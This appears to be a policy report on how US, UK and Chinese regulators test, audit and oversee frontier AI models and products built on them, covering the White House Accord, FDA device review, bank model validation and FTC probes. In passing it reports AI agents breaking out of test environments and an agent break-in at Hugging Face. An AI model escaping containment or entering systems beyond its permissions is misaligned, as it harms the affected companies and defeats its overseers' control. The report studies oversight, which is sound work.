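Gao reports that at the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved each partner's access. The arrangement resembled the last step of the procedure in Order 14409, but it came more than a month before the framework for that procedure was complete. Gao doesn't mention any legal order to OpenAI. The company may have agreed with the government's concerns, or it may have complied because of what had just happened to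 Anthropic.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. The June cases support her view, but there are only two, and neither is known to have begun with a company refusing a test. They show that the government can restrict a model it worries about, which may be enough to make most companies cooperate.

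A verifier can learn little about the models from the restrictions on Anthropic. The restrictions suggest that officials thought the cyber risk was high, but officials did not publish test results that an outsider could compare with Anthropic's own claims. When a company restores access, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a problem, added safeguards or persuaded officials that they had been wrong. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House, asking it to explain its criteria for evaluating models and questioning its basis for the restrictions. They wanted clear and transparent rules instead of changing ad hoc instructions.

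### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, after several of them disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. The accord asks for four layers of controls rather than a government test, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them. The companies agreed on dates for the controls at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

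| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and get problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
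| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

On paper, the auditor's task is more useful than the Illinois auditor's because the auditor must check whether the controls work, even if the company's own framework is weak.

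Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so the auditor may start work without agreed standards to audit against. The December commitments set a date for hiring auditors but not for finishing an audit. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal controls, so the companies under audit still have to help write the standard. Business Standard notes that the Accord also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

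The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Anyone else who wants to know what the auditor found will depend on the company's goodwill or the auditor's contract, such as METR's with Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concludes that the Accord's four commitments don't appear to go much further than frontier companies had already promised. Before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to bring in outside evaluators, and the Accord may require more change from the other four signatories. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI test its models and Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting.

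The Center for AI Safety thinks the most important part of the Accord could be a promise to meet regularly and set common standards. Companies have been wary of such meetings because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so. A signed pledge would probably not be much of a defence in court, but if the Accord makes companies more willing to talk, auditors might eventually get a shared standard.

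### Who could enforce it

Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A working group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is responsible for implementing the Accord. The group is part of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October.

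Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Neither enforces the Accord itself, but the FTC, which has a separate inquiry into AI developers, can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could probably bring a case against a company that falsely advertised that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls. It would find it much harder to act against a company that failed to hire an auditor and admitted it.

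Section 4 of Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime, and hacking statutes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. A developer whose agent broke into a company's computers during a test could argue that nobody meant it to. Clayton rejects that argument. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him as saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That kind of responsibility may be easier to establish in a civil suit than in a criminal trial.

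Under state law, California's attorney general can enforce a company's Accord commitments if the company writes them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, but only until the company revises the framework. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Discovery in that suit could bring out internal records before any federal body has asked for them.

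The federal position may change early in 2027. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish in mid-February, two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. By then its members will know which companies met them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites reports that the charter raises the question of whether developers should be legally required to report breaches. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

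### Speed, secrecy and who checks the NSA

The administration's main argument for keeping these measures voluntary is speed. Trump says the United States must stay ahead of China, and he called off signing an earlier version of the June order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Vice President JD Vance presented the Accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Delay can also harm security, because models that find weaknesses in software help the people who repair them. The order aims to get such models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

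This is a reason for a short review with a fixed limit, but not for keeping the review's rules secret. The government could publish who decides, what access officials expect and how a company can object without delaying releases, and companies would know in advance what to prepare.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the test itself. A detailed cyber benchmark could reveal weaknesses in real systems, and developers could train their models on published tasks. There is also some reason to hide the threshold, because a developer that knew it could present a model as falling just below it. But officials can describe the procedure while keeping the test material secret. CAISI's parent institute did roughly this in July, when it launched a public programme to evaluate models on data it withholds from developers.

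The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The criticism slightly overstates the Director's control, since the order has the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark with the NSA and requires the Director to consult other officials. But they are all part of the same administration, and the Director makes the final decision.

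The most serious error would be to score a model below the threshold because testers failed to elicit its best performance. The public knows about METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol because METR published them. If the NSA had the same difficulties, it could classify the result, and the developer might truthfully announce that the government had not designated its model.

The NSA may also have an interest in the outcome. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may judge it differently from one that only tests it. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to get a second opinion, although no evidence has emerged that it has influenced a decision.

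The Federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres as outside assessors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners. None exist now, so nobody can tell why one bank gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

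The proposal would solve the technical part of the problem, because a second team could rerun the benchmark and notice poor elicitation without making anything public. It would do less for independence, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could more easily tell the NSA that it had made a technical mistake than that the threshold was wrong. Publishing the number of models reviewed and designated each year would reveal little secret information and would at least show whether the system was in use.

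### What the next president could undo

A president can end a reporting requirement created by executive order without asking Congress or showing that it has failed, as Trump did with Biden's on the first day of his second term. Voluntary commitments are no more secure. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the sixteen companies that had signed safety commitments under Biden whether they would keep them. Only some explicitly said yes, according to *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

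Order 14409 would be even easier to abandon, because the administration can stop inviting companies to take part without revoking anything. It could also rewrite the framework, and the public would have no earlier text to compare with the new one. A statute would last longer, and bills pending in Congress would require testing or audits. Export controls already rest on a statute, so a president who ended the voluntary tests could still legally restrict some models, but would have less evidence for deciding which ones.

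## How sector regulators check products built on frontier models

A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model already answers to regulators whose powers come from Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the US market until its maker shows that it works, and bank supervisors can examine how a bank tests the software it uses for loans and payments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make most companies hand over the evidence for what they tell customers. A new president can't revoke these powers as Trump revoked Biden's order, but can appoint people who use them less. However, these powers mostly apply to a product and the company that sells it, and the underlying model often comes from another company.

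### How the FDA reviews a device

The FDA judges a device by its intended use, the medical purpose its maker claims for it. If one company uses a frontier model to draft X-ray reports for radiologists and another uses the same model to tell patients whether they need an ambulance, the FDA treats these as two devices that need different evidence.

The evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk. For the riskiest devices, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to classify it as a new type. FDA staff review the maker's data and normally don't run their own tests. "FDA-cleared" means that the FDA found the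 device substantially equivalent to an earlier one, so a verifier should look up the earlier device and ask whether the comparison makes sense for software that writes free text.

Some hospital software never goes through FDA review. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress excluded certain software that supports a health professional's decisions, on conditions that include letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further. For example, according to the National Law Review, the FDA won't enforce device requirements against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use, if the software meets all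 the other criteria for exclusion. A tool that influences treatment may therefore reach patients without any FDA review. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, so a hospital can at least check whether a product is on it.

The maker of an authorised device normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks involved. Suppose a company plans to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners, and promises to release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. The company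 can't use the plan to release a version that fails the test or to make a change the plan doesn't cover.

So the FDA approves the test before anyone knows the result. Its inspectors can later check the company's records to see whether it ran the test and applied the limit, but patients may have been using the new version for some time by then.

### What the FDA has decided about language models

These plans suit companies that train their own models. A company that rents a frontier model can't easily describe the next change in advance, because the model's developer decides what it will be. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling changes, which include change control plans, range from the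 maker documenting them in its own quality system to the FDA authorising them before they take effect.

On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The official in charge has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The same article reports that in 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation speeds up development and review, but it doesn't mean the FDA has cleared the product.

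The FDA traditionally relies on tests across a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the agency now thinks the range for generative devices may be too large for this to be practical. The agency is considering an approach based loosely on how doctors qualify, in which the maker would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm that it works under real or realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists methods for the second stage, from tests on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. Shadow deployment falls between these two, with the device processing real cases but its output not affecting anyone's care.

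Medical device makers can test a product on the task it will actually do, such as reading X-rays, and compare its answers with what was wrong with the patients. They therefore don't need the proxies used to test AI models for weapons risks.

The amount of evidence the FDA wants would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Independence is hard to judge in a conversation, because a chatbot may begin by explaining a symptom and end by telling the patient what to do. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess risk over whole conversations (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). It also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice any less directive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part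 approach but says the term "device" shouldn't include software outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include device makers and developers of the underlying models.

The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Patients would then face some of the risk that testing now removes, and the exchange makes sense only if monitoring can detect problems quickly.

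Another proposal would let developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the FDA, which makers of devices built on those models could cite in their own applications. HLTH (2026) reports that the file could include training methods, known limitations, safety measures and health-related evaluations. Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their own products were safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Developers would have a commercial reason to take part, since device makers might prefer a model with a file. The file would be most useful to officials if it named the exact model version in the device and the developer updated it with every change.

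### A hospital tool whose model changes

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports using a frontier model over the internet. The FDA authorised the tool partly because the tool found 184 of 200 collapsed lungs (92%) in stored images. Eight months later, the model's developer replaces it with one that scores higher on general benchmarks. On the same 200 images, the tool would now find 172 (86%).

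Even if everyone told the truth, the FDA saw evidence about a particular combination of model, instructions and filters, and the hospital is now using a different one. The tool could work less well without the new model being worse at medicine. If a developer broadens its biology safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5, a medical tool built on its model could refuse some legitimate requests.

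| Who | What they learn about the update | What they can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What changed in the model, but perhaps not how the tool uses it | Weights, training records and test logs |
| Device maker | What the developer announces or the contract requires | The new model's answers, and its own instructions and test images |
| Hospital | What the device maker passes on | The tool's reports on its own patients |
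| FDA | A new application if the change needs one; otherwise mainly what it finds in inspections or reports of harm | The device maker's evidence and records |

The device maker is best placed to catch the problem. If it can stay on the old version for a few weeks, it can rerun the 200 images on the new one and see the 12 extra misses before any patient is affected. If its software always calls the developer's newest version, the new model may be used on patients before the device maker has tested it. A contract that requires advance notice and continued access to the old version is part of the safety evidence, and a hospital should ask to see those terms. They only delay the switch if the developer eventually retires the old version.

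The hospital is unlikely to notice the fall by itself. If it sees ten collapsed lungs a month, the expected number of misses rises from 0.8 to 1.4. By a standard calculation, it would need about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, even if the original 92% were known exactly. That would take 19 months, by which time the developer would probably have changed the model again. A device maker that pooled results from 20 such hospitals would have enough cases in about a month. Someone would still have to confirm which patients had a collapsed lung, because a tool's missed cases don't appear in its own reports.

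If the FDA finds a serious danger, it can order the device maker to recall the tool, but the model stays on sale to everyone else. The FDA may also have trouble inspecting the model. The legal definition of a device includes components, so the agency could argue that its powers extend to a model used in a device. But the model's developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose service and makes no medical claims.

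### How banks validate their models

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to check their own models. Their best-known guidance, SR 11-7, dates from April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover chatbots built on frontier models.

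For the models it does cover, such as those that predict loan defaults, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes three parts of validation:

1. Reviewers examine whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the intended use.
2. They compare the model's outputs with what happened. If it predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
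3. The bank continues to monitor the model as its customers, products and markets change.

Validation normally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it closely. The reviewers should practise "effective challenge", which requires the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. They can be bank employees, as the agencies care more about the rigour of the review than the reviewers' place in the organisation. A verifier should therefore ask for an example of a model that the reviewers delayed or changed.

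These tasks remain when a bank buys a model from a supplier. The agencies accept that the supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still describe validation by internal or outside reviewers, and continued checks of the results, as sound practice. With a model that predicts loan defaults, a bank can do much of this without the supplier's help, because it eventually learns who repaid. This is harder with a chatbot, because there is no single outcome to compare its answers with.

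The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it won't by itself lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

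### What examiners now ask about generative AI

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The OCC says the framework creates no new requirements, and it doesn't expect banks to grade themselves against it.

Bank examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the tier depends on the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its output, and where the system came from. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos, so examiners can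 infer fairly little about the tier from a frontier model's general capability.

The OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that gives different answers to the same question or changes when its supplier updates it. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis, reports that examiners may ask whether suppliers must warn banks before changing how their AI works. They may also ask whether the people who review the AI's decisions do more than click "approve" and have the skills, information and power to reject them.

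Older contracts may not cover any of this. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* cites the law firm Polsinelli, which advises that a supplier could switch the underlying model, or add an agent, under a contract that predates both. The firm recommends terms covering notice of changes, audit rights and liability. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with a frontier developer, but a community bank probably can't.

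Under the Bank Service Company Act, bank supervisors can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The FDA would have more trouble claiming a similar power over suppliers. The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, so it probably applies to a company that processes a bank's payments with AI. It is less clear whether the Act applies to the developer of a general-purpose model that the company uses.

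Reuters reported in October that examiners from the three US agencies had been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace what the agents did, and how they would shut an agent down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). An examiner can check the shutdown process by asking the bank to switch an agent off.

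The UK's principles for managing model risk at banks are, on paper, broader than the US guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them in 2023. They define a model broadly enough to include one with qualitative output, such as text, and don't exclude generative AI as the US guidance does. They call for independent validation and a named senior manager to take responsibility. But they were written for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, so many smaller banks aren't covered. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, relies mainly on general rules such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose chatbot misstates its fees could breach that duty whatever technology the chatbot uses.

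UK regulators can also directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. If the Treasury designated a frontier developer, regulators could demand information from it without going through a bank. They would look for threats to financial services, such as an outage that stops several banks at once. According to Reuters, the Bank of England has been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because it fears that AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected.

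### When a safety claim is deceptive

The FTC can examine a developer directly, whether or not its model is in a regulated product. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so evidence it gathers afterwards doesn't help.

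The FTC would have an easy case against the maker of the X-ray tool if the company kept advertising 92% after learning that the figure had fallen to 86%. Anthropic's CB-2 finding would be harder to challenge because it is a judgement in a technical document, and the FTC would have to show that it was likely to influence customers as well as mislead them. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company claimed in a sales brochure that its model "cannot help anyone build a weapon". It has less to challenge when a company makes no such claims, though leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

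The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company made no misleading statement. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the agency has used its authority against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC might make a similar argument against a developer whose careless containment let an agent escape, but it would have to link the escape to an injury to consumers.

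To get evidence, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still doesn't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). About two weeks later, the FTC sent demands to both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands, each more than 50 pages long, are for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also wants testimony from senior executives and plans to send demands to third parties.

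Asking for both incident records and marketing materials lets investigators compare what staff knew on a given date with what the company was telling customers. California's attorney general would need the same kind of evidence to prove a false statement under SB 53. The FTC generally has to keep such material confidential, so outsiders may not see it unless the agency brings a case. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. An investigation alone is not evidence that either company's claims were false.

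The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. He also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with US industry leadership than with regulation. Even if the FTC wins a case, it usually gets an order against the deceptive practice first, and penalties if the company later violates the order. The FTC cannot approve a frontier model before release or set a maximum level of risk.

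### How far to rely on these regulators

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. They also know what failure looks like in their own industry. An FDA reviewer can ask how many collapsed lungs a tool misses, which is meaningful to a hospital in a way that a general benchmark score isn't. The FDA can refuse to authorise the tool if the evidence is poor. The US laws and orders that deal specifically with frontier models give no official a comparable power over those models.

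One objection is that bank supervisors' tools don't yet fit the technology. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that SR 26-2 leaves banks to work out many concerns about AI agents for themselves. The OCC's framework helps its examiners ask better questions but doesn't define an adequate answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the bank agencies to rescind recent policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC is asking how examinations can avoid discouraging banks from experimenting. An examiner who finds a poorly controlled agent may therefore have less power to get it fixed than the long history of bank supervision suggests.

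Better guidance could solve these problems, but it wouldn't give sector regulators a reason to test for the most severe risks. Like the EU's conformity assessments, an FDA review of the X-ray tool wouldn't show whether the underlying model helps experts design novel weapons. The FDA would have little reason to check, because someone planning to misuse the model would use another product or the developer's own interface. A bank examiner would have just as little reason to check whether the model could automate AI research.

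Sector regulators can also miss a risk that their industries share. In their guidance, US banking regulators ask each bank to consider how its models depend on common data and assumptions, but a bank can't see how many of its competitors rely on the same frontier model. If a faulty update reached hundreds of banks and hospitals on the same day, each would investigate its own tool, and each regulator would hear only from its own industry. The developer would be the first to see the problem across both industries, and in most cases it would have no duty to tell the FDA or the OCC.

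## Government testing and filing in the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

No law requires developers to let the British government test their models. In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has to test it against a state standard and file the results. South Korea's science ministry is entitled to the results of developers' own risk assessments for the largest models. Japan's government can ask companies for information but can't fine those that refuse. The four governments get different evidence, and most of it is of little use for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

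### How British officials get a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside a government department. Major developers give it access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026. He described its role as building evidence about risks, assessing models' safeguards and suggesting mitigations, though developers can ignore its suggestions.

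Developers decide what AISI receives, and outsiders mostly have to infer it from the results. AISI had two successive checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, for example. A good agreement would also cover versions without safeguards, access to the model's written reasoning and enough time to use both, but no statute guarantees any of these.

In the paper that introduced AISI in November 2023, the British government said that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe. In a second paper, in February 2024, it said AISI would publish selected results but hold back proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI would also keep details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare for the tests. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish, or never received the model.

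### When a developer declines

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company as saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations while the company worked with the US government to expand access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

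Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted time to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

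By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI was evaluating Opus 5.5, which had been on sale for almost three weeks.

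If a developer sells a model to the public, AISI can still open an account like any other customer and test it, but only with the filters on. It could not do even this with Mythos 5.1. That matters for Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 weapons capabilities, because the finding is based partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1.

A company that declines faces no penalty beyond, mainly, publicity, and can release its model on schedule. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Computer Weekly reported that an earlier committee of MPs was worried by accounts that AISI could not get some models before deployment, despite promises companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

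In October, Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Two committees ask for a law

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, and the government has not introduced a bill for one. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, when the House of Lords discussed AI legislation, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's work (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

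In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's help.

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a broader law on 14 September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that UK laws apply to AI mostly when somebody deploys it, so they put more responsibility on users than on designers. Regulators can't test a system before release or stop a release they consider unacceptably risky. The committee wants a bill that puts heavier duties on riskier systems and models, and a single AI regulator to enforce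 them. Its concerns are mainly discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so a law built on its proposals would not automatically cover a claim like CB-2.

A committee of MPs addressed frontier models more directly in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British system, including no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to halt deployment. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training,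 delay or ban deployment, and suspend services.

The committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI. Companies may speak more openly to researchers than to officials who can punish them, so the separation could protect the relationships AISI has built. It would probably protect them only partly, because companies would expect bad results to reach the regulator anyway.

A legal right of access would also have limits. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's reach. Parliament could follow the EU and attach duties to selling a model in the UK. This would cover Opus 5.5, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain. If the White House turned its request into a binding order, a US company might have to choose between obeying its own government and staying in the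 British market.

The government has so far preferred smaller steps. It said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and it promised support for AI verification. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He offered companies AISI's expertise in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and wants countries to agree on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. His government's budget added £500 million for a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI. More money would let AISI test more thoroughly, but developers could still withhold their models.

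### A Chinese chatbot from test to filing

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to companies that only research a model or use it internally. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so Opus 5.5 has never needed to go through the procedure.

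Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice this covers chatbots for the general public. A typical one goes through these steps:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the training data and the chatbot's answers against the security standard.
2. Senior staff sign the assessment, including the person legally responsible for the company.
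3. The company sends it to the provincial cyberspace office with supporting material, such as its blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Officials review the material and question the chatbot themselves. The case then goes to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

Under the older rules on algorithms, a company files within ten working days after its service starts. For public chatbots, the filing works more like an approval, since companies normally wait for it to be accepted before a full launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions and that some companies needed months of changes to pass. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services. An app that only connects to a model already on the list can use a simpler registration with the local office.

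The CAC keeps its powers over a service after the provider files. Under Article 19, Chinese officials, unlike British ones, can inspect the service and require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give technical support.

### What passing the Chinese test shows

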